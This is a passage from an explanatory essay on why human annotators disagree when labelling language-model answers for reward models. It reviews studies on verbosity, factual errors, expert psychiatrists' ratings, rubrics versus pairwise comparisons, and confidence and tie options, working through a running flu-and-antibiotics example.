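| Aesthetic taste | Mostly creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
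| Capabilities | Refusing because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to 161% and 162%, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes. With at most 150 pairs examined per collection, a share of 24% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points or more.

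Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes. They count over 75% of disagreements as influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as noise, as standard reward models do, but weaker evidence that the annotators differed in their values.

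One of their examples is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Two annotators who split over this may agree on what makes a good answer but disagree about what the user wanted, which the user could clarify in a sentence. In another example, the user has overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asks for an explanation. How technical it should be depends on how much physics the user knows. Both cases look like Stevenson's disagreements in belief about somebody else's attitudes or situation, yet they are classed under underspecification and complexity, alongside matters of taste.

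Verbosity, the largest category, is ambiguous too. An annotator may pick the longer answer because she enjoys detail or because she assumes that it is better researched. Part of the disagreement over length seems to be personal taste. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models. Length consistently affected some people's ratings more than others'. Those who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. These differences are hard to use, however. A typical participant held only six conversations, and adding personal information improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

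Doctors' judgments provide a more direct test of whether missing information makes people disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied a dataset in which physicians decided whether a model's medical answer met a stated criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For 8,526 cases, HealthBench also recorded whether a separate group of physicians had found the prompt uncertain, and why. The disagreement rate was 28.0% where the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

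Physicians disagreed more when they had to guess at the patient's circumstances, but not when medical knowledge was uncertain. Perhaps in the latter case they all knew the question was open and agreed on how an answer should handle that. But the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nothing else that Borgohain and Mariathas tried explained much more. They also could not separate lasting differences of opinion from passing ones, because no physician judged the same case twice.

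The "errors" row in the table covers more than factual uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why an error might divide annotators. Some may fail to detect it, or all may see it and differ over how much it matters. In the flu example, Ines and a pharmacist would split for the first reason, and Karim and his colleague for the second. The 14% and 24% include both kinds of disagreement, without separating them. A disagreement may be counted under verbosity instead if an annotator can't judge the facts and goes by length.

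### Mistakes that cause no disagreement

An error can divide annotators only if at least one of them notices it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated how well crowdworkers notice errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models of the time, such as Llama 2 and Falcon.

In the first experiment, one group of workers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error while another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though other workers had noticed them.

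In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked errors in the new texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Excluding refusals, the crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and this gap was wider for authoritative answers and narrower for cautious ones. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers noted that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

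Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own ratings, which they used as the expert standard, were not strictly unbiased. Overall scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but this could partly be because good answers sound more assertive.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, write two long factual answers to each question, and then planted errors in one of them. Three non-expert annotators compared the answers. On average they declared a tie 18% of the time, and when they did choose, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time. They therefore picked the better answer in about 63% of all their judgments and the worse one in about 19%. Because the researchers planted the errors by hand, the result measures how well people notice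 errors, not how often a model makes them. The researchers did not vary the tone, so the study doesn't test the effect of assertiveness.

These mistakes show up as disagreement only when annotators make them on different pairs. Suppose three annotators never declare ties and each picks the worse answer in 23% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they split on about 53% of pairs and all pick the worse answer in about 1%, so a majority vote picks the worse answer in about 13%. If they all make mistakes on the same pairs, they never split, and the majority vote is wrong in the full 23%. The disagreement rate therefore can't show how accurate the annotators are, since each one is equally accurate in both cases.

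Real annotators are probably somewhere in between. A confident tone tends to mislead readers in the same direction, which makes their mistakes less independent. When all four MultiPref annotators prefer a confident falsehood, the pair is not in Zhang and colleagues' sample of diverging pairs. It counts as a high-agreement preference, the kind of label developers trust most. The share of disagreements due to error therefore doesn't measure how much error the data contain, and counting disagreements understates factual uncertainty.

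*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 items from users' conversations with models. Most concerned recommendations, feelings, politics or morals, and only 12 responses made factual claims. Nine of those 12 contained at least one error, often a plausible one, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Twice, a user picked the option with the most errors. Twelve responses are too few to estimate a rate, but the mix of topics suggests that hidden factual errors can't explain most preferences in casual chat.

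PRISM's participants said they cared about truth, rating the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. But Chen and colleagues found that features such as length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with participants' ratings of responses as text measures of the qualities they had said they wanted. This doesn't show that participants didn't care about accuracy, because text measures can't check whether a claim is true, and many participants couldn't either. They may have cared about accuracy as much as they said but relied on poor signs of it.

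Annotators' values can also affect their judgments about facts, so an annotator who reports a factual error may simply dislike the answer. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different question. Workers marked these answers as less factual, even though irrelevance does not make an answer less true and the instructions told them to judge factuality in absolute terms. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in a multi-model study that combined evaluators' scores with qualitative observations. Evaluators often did not separate correctness from relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

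### Psychiatrists who disagreed on principle

Experts should miss fewer errors than crowdworkers, so their remaining disagreements should be more about values. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far experts agree by asking three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then worked alone, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

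The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Values under 0.40 are conventionally considered poor, and those for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

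The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can do. Expert A's scores on this factor averaged 3.8 and Expert C's averaged 2.1. In interviews afterwards, Expert C reported giving high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

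Jafari and colleagues trace the scores to three clinical philosophies. Expert A put safety first and asked "could this hurt someone?" about each reply. Expert B cared most about whether a reply would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help. Expert C considered cultural context crucial and worried that a model has no information about a user's isolation or access to care. The researchers argue that an average of the three scores reflects nobody's clinical judgment, and that more raters or better measurement would not remove the conflict.

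The boundaries scores support this well, because the experts' stated rules match how they rated. The wider claim has weaker support, because having only one psychiatrist per philosophy makes it hard to separate the philosophy from the person, and because the interviews came after the ratings. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scores. It first describes 5 as the best score on every factor, then treats Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that Expert C saw more danger. If 5 meant safest, Expert C saw less danger than the others, which would weaken the paper's description of Expert C as uniformly severe.

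The philosophies also contain factual beliefs. Expert B warned that someone who gets a cold but safe reply may close the chat and not try again. A study of users could test this prediction. If it were false, Expert B might score cold replies more generously without any change in values. Stevenson's wage dispute mixed beliefs and attitudes in the same way.

Scores and pairwise comparisons can also make the same disagreement look different. Jafari and colleagues report that when Expert A gave 4 for boundaries, Expert C gave 2 in 96% of cases. But Expert C gave 2 to 92% of all the replies, so a 4 from Expert A made a 2 from Expert C only slightly more likely. The two experts applied different standards rather than ranking the replies in opposite orders. Had they compared replies in pairs, Expert C would have found most pairs equally lacking on this factor, and the disagreement would have appeared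 mainly where only one reply had the reminder.

### Two ways of sorting the causes

Several researchers have classified the causes of disagreement, partly to help developers choose a remedy. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into noise and signal. Noise is unwanted variation that hides the true label, caused for example by inattention or unclear guidelines. Signal arises when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. They recommend that developers reduce noise and keep signal.

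*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to distinguish five sources of annotation problems. Error occurs when an annotator does not follow the instructions. Ambiguity occurs when the instructions contain too little information to determine the label, and impossibility occurs when the data contain too little. Subjectivity means that the label depends on the annotator's implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions. The fifth source, identity, arises when the wrong kind of annotator does the work, such as an AI model standing in for people in a survey of human preferences.

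Applied to the flu example, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Annotator | Kraus and Kroll | Harvey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, who guesses at the medicine | Noise | Impossibility or subjectivity |
| Ines, if she were wrongly sure that antibiotics cure flu | Signal | Subjectivity |
| Tom, who can't rank accuracy against kindness | Noise if his vote wavers | Subjectivity |
| Karim, who puts kindness first | Signal | Subjectivity |
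| Joe, who clicks without reading | Noise | Error |

Both schemes handle Joe and Karim sensibly but handle an annotator who is sincerely wrong poorly. Her vote comes from her beliefs and experience, as Karim's comes from his priorities, so a developer who follows Kraus and Kroll would preserve a mistaken medical belief as a legitimate point of view.

Kraus and Kroll try to limit this by classifying tasks. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so disagreement there is noise. Identifying sexist language depends on personal background, so much of the disagreement is signal. Labelling an ambiguous image falls in between. But a preference judgment about flu belongs at both ends of this scale, because the claim about antibiotics is either true or false, while how much sympathy to show has no right answer. Tom's case poses the opposite problem, because his wavering looks like noise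 even though he is struggling to settle a question of values.

Harvey and colleagues separate more cases. Their category of impossibility fits the PostgreSQL prompt and the underspecified cases in HealthBench, where the text lacks something the annotator needs. It fits Ines less well, because their remedies for impossibility are to reprocess the data or filter it out, whereas nothing is wrong with the flu pair and a reference book would settle the medical point. Their remedy for subjectivity is clearer instructions. A rule that accuracy outranks tone would settle Tom's vote and overrule Karim's, but an annotator who believed in antibiotics for flu could follow that rule and still pick the wrong answer.

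Unanimous labels can still be wrong, because annotators can agree while all applying the same flawed assumption. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of how to model annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. A widespread false belief is systematic, so a model can learn it as readily as it learns a preference for short answers.

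Disagreements caused by unclear instructions are also hard to distinguish from those caused by conflicting values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) sort disagreements over safety labels into failures to understand or carry out the task, ambiguous policies, and differences in values. They acknowledge that the last two overlap, because making a vague policy precise often means choosing whose values to follow. For example, if a revised rubric required an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, the three psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries would give similar scores, but Expert A could still think the reminder unnecessary.

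*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey on the labelling of abusive comments, calls a disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get missing context, expertise or more time, and irreducible if it stays the same. This correctly classes both versions of Ines as reducible and Karim as irreducible. But nobody can apply the test to a finished set of labels, because it requires giving raters something new and seeing whose votes change. It also treats time as a kind of information. Tom might make up his mind after another hour's thought without learning anything new about flu, so a disagreement can be reducible without being factual.

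## Asking about facts and values in separate questions

A developer who is still writing the questionnaire can ask annotators about their beliefs and their values separately. The form can replace "which answer is better?" with one question about what is true and others about what the annotator wants if the facts are taken as given.

For the flu answers, three questions would be enough:

1. Do antibiotics act on flu viruses?
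2. Suppose they don't, so that A is right and B is wrong. Which answer is better?
3. Suppose they do, so that B is right and A is wrong. Which answer is better?

Question 1 asks for a belief. The other two fix the facts and ask only about priorities. In expected-utility terms, they reveal whether $u(A,s)-u(B,s)$ is positive or negative in each state, which an ordinary vote blends with the probabilities. On a form with no tie button and no way to express doubt, the five annotators might answer like this:

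| Annotator | Do antibiotics act on flu? | Better if they don't | Better if they do | Original vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | No (a guess) | A | B | A |
| Tom | No | A (after hesitating) | B | A |
| Ruth | No | B (a coin toss) | B | B |
| Karim | No | B | B | B |
| Joe | Yes (the option on the left) | A | A | A |

The file omits the words in brackets, so Ines and Tom submit identical forms, as do Ruth and Karim. Joe's form looks suspicious because he prefers a curt, wrong answer to B, which is kind and correct. If B had been on the left, his form would have looked sensible.

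The form helps most with an annotator who is wrongly sure that antibiotics cure flu. In an ordinary comparison she votes for B, as Karim does. On the form she answers "yes, A, B", and a developer who knows the medicine can ignore her first answer and count her second, which discards her mistake but keeps her preference for correct advice. Among the original five annotators, question 2 splits two against two once the developer throws out Joe's form. This removes A's lead and leaves a disagreement that isn't about medicine.

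If question 1 asked for a percentage, as Manski recommended, it would also tell Ines and Mara apart.

The drawback is that an answer may contain dozens of claims, and no annotator can work through every combination of them being true or false. Developers use coarser forms.

### Rating each quality on its own

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the rating form used for one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement. About a thousand annotators in the United States rated answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and passed or failed them on safety. Complexity and verbosity are meant to be descriptive, so a top mark for verbosity means that an answer is long for what the prompt requested, which may be good or bad. Helpfulness is the overall rating. The form has no question about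 how much each quality should matter, so a developer has to infer this from how helpfulness varies with the other ratings.

One example in the guidelines shows the separation working. A user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" gets full marks for correctness and helpfulness, while a reply that gives the same answer in a full sentence loses a point only for helpfulness. With the flu answers, Karim could similarly give B a low mark for correctness and a high one for helpfulness. A developer couldn't see his reason, because the form has no scale for warmth, but could see that he wasn't mistaken about antibiotics.

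In practice, HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. Annotators also agreed with one another about as much on correctness as on helpfulness in the first round of collection, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for both. If one rating recorded facts and the other partly recorded taste, annotators should have agreed more about the facts.

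Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy was the main thing left to judge because nearly all the answers were coherent. In the first HelpSteer dataset, where coherence varied more, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.85. If this explanation is right, the higher correlation in the later dataset would mean that annotators gave real priority to truth.

Some of that priority may have come from the instructions. The annotators went on to compare the two answers directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for that step. Annotators had to put instruction following first and correctness second, ahead of formatting and clarity. They were supposed to look things up when unsure, and to mark a correct answer as "much better" than an incorrect one. Under that rule Karim would have to report a strong preference for A, however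 he himself weighed accuracy against kindness.

The definition of correctness also creates some overlap, because it covers completeness as well as truth. Full marks require that no necessary detail is missing, and an answer that attempts the wrong task gets zero. An accurate answer that leaves out what the user needed therefore loses points on both scales. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar mixture in the successor dataset, where the keywords used to search annotators' comments for signs of correctness included "incomplete" and "missing" alongside "false".

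Finally, there may be a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the rating of each part. Hosking and colleagues saw something like this when workers marked off-topic answers as less factual. In the PRISM conversations, Chen and colleagues found that an answer's length was the strongest correlate of how factual participants thought it was, while a text measure of informational density had almost no association with their ratings. But PRISM's question combined "factual" with "informative", and longer answers may well be more informative.

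A correlation between two ratings can't show how much each of these explanations contributes, but an experiment that changes one thing at a time could. If adding a kind sentence to an answer raised its correctness rating, that would be a halo effect. If a planted error lowered its helpfulness rating even when the guidelines set no priorities, that would show that annotators care about truth.

Separate ratings give developers some control. The HelpSteer2 reward models predict all five scores, and a developer combines them with chosen weights. For the model built on Llama 3 70B, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The team could penalise wordiness without asking the annotators anything new. However, it found these weights by searching for the best score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, so the balance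 of values came from a benchmark. The extra ratings didn't improve accuracy on RewardBench in the later paper, where a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 and one trained on all five ratings scored 92.4.

### Is the feature there, or does it break the rule?

Another approach is to ask annotators only what a text or picture contains, then apply a written rule to their answers to reach a verdict. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same results as asking annotators for the verdict directly.

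The researchers used four sets of 2,000 items: pictures of clothing, meals and dogs, and comments from an online forum. Each set had an invented rule, such as a dress code or a school meal policy, that banned three features. In the descriptive condition, twenty participants per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then counted a violation whenever a participant reported at least one feature. In the normative condition, twenty participants saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer.

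The descriptive condition produced more violations in all four sets, although the two procedures should logically agree. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The labels differed significantly for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose descriptive labels were contested.

The researchers ruled out several explanations. Telling the descriptive group what the judgment was about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap. It also made no significant difference whether participants gave their verdict before or after ticking the features, or whether the question was about compliance or violation. One interpretation they offer is that people give the benefit of the doubt when reaching a verdict because a wrong verdict may harm somebody, while a factual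 mistake only misdescribes the world.

Expected utility makes this idea precise. Suppose a participant thinks there is a probability $p$ that a skirt counts as short. If a false accusation costs $c_F$ and a missed violation costs $c_M$, she should report a violation only when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a false accusation and a missed violation seem equally bad, the threshold for saying yes is one half, so someone who is 60% sure there was a violation says yes. If a false accusation seems twice as bad, the threshold is two thirds, and the same person says no without having changed their belief.

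Values can therefore affect the answer to a question that looks factual. The normative group was less likely to tick the box for 11 of the 12 features, even though the box was only for recording whether the feature was present. The same could happen on the flu form. An annotator who knows that calling B wrong will make a kind answer lose may want more certainty before doing so. A developer who wants to know annotators' beliefs, unaffected by their values, should probably ask about those beliefs before mentioning what depends on the answer, and perhaps ask different people about values.

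The difference carried over into models trained on the descriptive labels, which predicted people's verdicts less accurately and found violations too often. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore recommend that systems meant to apply rules as people do be trained on verdicts, and that dataset producers disclose the exact question they asked.

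Their features were only loosely factual, though. Whether a dog is large or a meal is high in sugar depends on the threshold a person uses, and the gap was widest where people disagreed about the threshold. Annotators have less room to be lenient when judging whether antibiotics act on flu viruses.

Asking language models about values instead of facts doesn't reliably change their answers. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified candidates from different demographic groups, and asked either who was likely to be chosen or who should be. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally more often when asked who should be chosen, by an average of 55 percentage points. GPT-5.5 did so less often, by 14 points, but this difference almost vanished when the researchers removed an instruction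 to select one candidate. When forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models favoured the one listed first.

### Accepting or rejecting each answer

Annotators can also judge whether each answer is acceptable instead of comparing answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried this with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts based on local online discussions of topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers written by language models, marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable in the Malaysian context, and gave a short reason. The researchers told them that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept all three or none.

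On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgments. Chua and colleagues argue that the usual procedure of keeping one winner discards answers with majority support, and that the agreement it measures can result from forcing people to choose.

Participants' high acceptance rate is enough to explain the 79%, so the figure doesn't show that the accepted answers represent different points of view. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each participant had a 65% chance of accepting any answer, regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted answers.

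The individual cases are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life. Two of them also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national language identity and workplace norms. A forced choice would have recorded the second answer as a loser, just like a bad answer.

Keeping only the winner also changed which answers looked popular. Answers in positions A, B and C won 57, 36 and 14 prompts respectively, but reached a majority on 79, 80 and 73. Tie-breaking may explain some of A's lead, because 44 prompts had no unique winner and the paper describes the tie-breaking rule only as arbitrary or dependent on the implementation. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis and make no claim about how common the pattern is in Malaysia. They selected 44 people, of whom 20 remained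 after the work was done and filtered.

Ruth could use this form to show that both flu answers are good enough, or that neither is. But the form wouldn't separate beliefs from values, because "acceptable" is still an overall verdict, even without a ranking. Karim and the annotator who is wrongly sure about antibiotics could both accept B and reject A, and no one could tell from the form which of them was wrong about the medicine.

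### Does judging the parts improve the whole?

Splitting a judgment takes time and is worth doing only if the answers to the smaller questions are good. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) reports a small test of this. Three annotators ranked the answers in one group of creative-writing pairs. For a separate group, they first scored how well each answer matched the request, how expressive and readable it was, how rich its content was, and how logical it was, then ranked the pair. Scoring the parts first raised agreement on the final ranking by 5 percentage points and slowed the work by only about 10%, because annotators spent most of their time reading.

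Each group had about a hundred pairs, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, since a checklist can lead everyone to weigh things the same way. None of the five scores was for factual accuracy, which isn't a natural criterion for a short story.

A larger study, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found evidence against splitting judgments into parts. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers to assess work on 30 realistic legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good or intermediate work, so they could check the lawyers' assessments against the intended order of quality. Each lawyer scored individual documents on some tasks with a rubric, a list of specific criteria that legal experts had written for the task, and on other tasks compared documents in pairs and picked the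 better one.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per assessment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is. They come from pooling all the lawyers' judgments on each task, about 17 for each pair of quality levels. If the judgments are independent and each is right 67% of the time, a majority of 17 is right more than 90% of the time. Pooling therefore turns a modest advantage into an almost perfect ranking. The second row is a better guide to how reliable a single lawyer's judgment is.

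Length accounts for much of even this modest advantage. Better documents tended to be longer, so the researchers had the weaker ones rewritten to reverse which was longer, and asked lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length is associated with about 66% of the margin by which the preference for better work exceeds the 50% expected by chance. If this held for the whole dataset, comparisons would put only about 56% of pairs in the intended order for reasons unrelated to length, barely more than the rubrics did. Yang and colleagues caution that length may be part of quality in law, where good work covers unusual cases.

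On individual rubric criteria, documents of different quality received the same mark about three quarters of the time. These rubrics may have covered the wrong things, since they weren't written to detect the differences that the prompts introduced.

The study also did not test separating facts from values. Its prompts varied depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance, and the researchers did not plant false statements of law for the lawyers to find. The result is a reason to be wary of reconstructing an overall preference from separate criteria, but it does not show whether asking directly about a specific claim would catch errors that a comparison misses. Yang and colleagues still think rubrics can help show why one document is better than another, and they suggest that annotators could work through a rubric before making a comparison.

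### Words that describe and judge at once

Some judgments may not separate into a factual part and a value part at all. Words like "curt" describe and criticise at once, and philosophers call them "thick". Putnam, whose standard example was "cruel", argued that nobody can state the word's descriptive part on its own without using "cruel" or a synonym. If he was right, asking annotators first whether an answer is cruel and then whether that is bad means asking the same question twice. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that judging whether something breaks a rule doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying the rule.

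Annotator questionnaires contain many such words. An answer fails HelpSteer2's safety question if it contains any curse word, which is an almost purely descriptive criterion. An answer also fails if it contains "harmful content", and the psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies differed widely about harm. Suppose Karim calls answer A harmful because it would leave a sick person feeling dismissed, and Tom calls B harmful because it recommends a useless drug. They may expect the same consequences from each answer, but a developer who treats "harmful" as a factual label will record a disagreement about facts.

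Even a question about a date can cause this trouble, as in Chua and colleagues' example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Annotators who agree on these facts could still answer "is 1957 correct?" differently, because they disagree about which event the question is about or whose history should come first.

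These examples show that a question can look factual without being so, but not that every question mixes facts and values to the same degree. The developer can ask when Malaya became independent and when Malaysia was formed, and check the answers in any reference book. That leaves a choice about which event to put first, or whether to mention both. Similarly, instead of using the word "harmful", the developer can ask whether B would make patients more likely to take antibiotics they don't need, which a study could answer, and then ask how that compares with leaving them frightened.

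Better wording won't fully separate facts from values, because somebody has to decide which consequences to ask about, and that choice reflects values too, as in Stevenson's wage dispute. Someone who includes a question about needless antibiotics but none about loneliness has already favored some values over others.

But a form can be useful without fully separating fact from value in every judgment. It could ask about the one or two claims that a reference book can settle and then ask for an ordinary comparison, which would keep most of the speed of the lawyers' comparisons. An annotator who is wrong about antibiotics would be easy to spot, even though nobody could say exactly how much of Karim's "harmful" is description and how much is judgment.

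## Confidence ratings, ties and "cannot judge" options

A developer who wants to keep the ordinary comparison can still let annotators express doubt. The form can offer "slightly better" as well as "much better", a tie button, a "cannot judge" button or a slider for confidence. Each of these records that an annotator hesitated, but not why. For the flu answers, the same report could have at least three meanings:

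| Report | Small difference in worth | Doubt about the facts | Doubt about priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is slightly better" | A's accuracy just outweighs B's kindness | A is probably the correct answer | Accuracy probably matters more |
| "Tie" | The answers are equally good | Either answer could be correct | Neither accuracy nor kindness clearly comes first |
| "60% sure that A is better" | The gap is so small that A would win about six times in ten | There is a 60% chance that A is correct | There is a 60% chance that accuracy should come first |

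Treating every "slightly better" as a small difference in quality would misread Ines's rating. She thinks one answer is much better than the other, and she chose "slightly better" only because she can't tell which. Training a reward model to give such pairs similar scores would teach it to score correct medical advice almost the same as incorrect advice.

Stated strength may still carry some information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like answers that draw on stored personal details, using a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with "about the same" in the middle. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 51 of them (68%). This included 34 of the 46 answers they had first called much better (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had called slightly better (59%), but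 the 15-point gap could easily be chance with so few comparisons. The researchers tested their model only on the strong preferences. This is a reasonable way to avoid unstable labels, but it keeps every label from an annotator who is firmly mistaken.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to put wider gaps between scores where a signal suggests a stronger preference. On MultiPref, whose annotators marked each preference as slight or clear, adding the stated strength raised the score on the RewardBench 2 test by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four annotators instead raised it by 3.0 points. The paper attributes the weak result for stated strength to noise in people's reports and an imbalance between the two labels. Ambiguity in the "slight" label may also contribute, since annotators may choose it because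 they doubt the facts, which doesn't mean the scores should be close. Agreement has a different weakness, because all four annotators may prefer the same response on the basis of the same false belief.

### A report in two parts

In a two-part report, the annotator answers the three questions about the flu answers with numbers. She first gives the chance that A is medically right, then the strength of her preference if A is right and if it isn't. In the table below, positive numbers favour A, negative numbers favour B, and the overall margin is the expected-utility sum.

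| Annotator | Chance that A is right | Strength if A is right | Strength if B is right | Overall margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Leo | 80% | +0.5 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Tom | 100% | −0.4 to +0.6 | −1.5 | −0.4 to +0.6 |
| Ruth | 100% | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Karim | 100% | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

On an ordinary scale, Ines and Leo would both click "A slightly better", and Tom and Ruth might both declare a tie. With the two-part report, a developer who looks up the medicine can replace every percentage with 100%. Ines's margin then rises from 0.2 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this raises her chance of picking A from 55% to 73%. Leo's margin rises to 0.5, and his chance to 62%. The other three margins do not change.

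Tom needs to be able to enter a range. If the form accepted only one number, he would probably enter one near zero, and his answer would look like Ruth's.

The largest correction, from −1 to +1, is for an annotator who shares Ines's priorities but is certain that antibiotics cure flu. A "cannot judge" button helps only when annotators know they are unsure, so it would not catch this annotator's mistake.

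The strength numbers are the less reliable half of the report, because one person's +1 may not mean the same as another's, and people seem to weigh things differently when they give numbers than when they choose. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 people were asked to choose, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people named the cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the complete clean-up. The psychologists who ran the study had predicted this, on the theory that people give the more prominent consideration more weight when they choose. If accuracy is the prominent consideration in the flu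 case, annotators might give it more weight when they click than when they fill in numbers, and it isn't obvious which response shows what they value.

### Telling indifference from indecision

A tie button is ambiguous even when everyone knows the facts, because Ruth can press it when she is indifferent and Tom can press it when he is undecided. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a paper on French university admissions, treats indifference as information and incomparability, Tom's state, as a lack of information.

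Philosophers tell the two apart by making a small improvement to one option, such as adding the friendly sentence that would decide the matter for Ruth but might leave Tom torn. Call answer A with that sentence added A+. The developer has to ask both annotators to compare A+ with A as well as with B, because the test shows nothing if they don't notice the improvement. The improvement must also be small, since a long sympathetic paragraph would settle the matter for Tom too.

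Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, explain how the difference gets lost. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. The priorities that favour A add up to a total $s^+$, and those that favour B add up to $s^-$. Two quantities then matter:

$$r = s^+ + s^- \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

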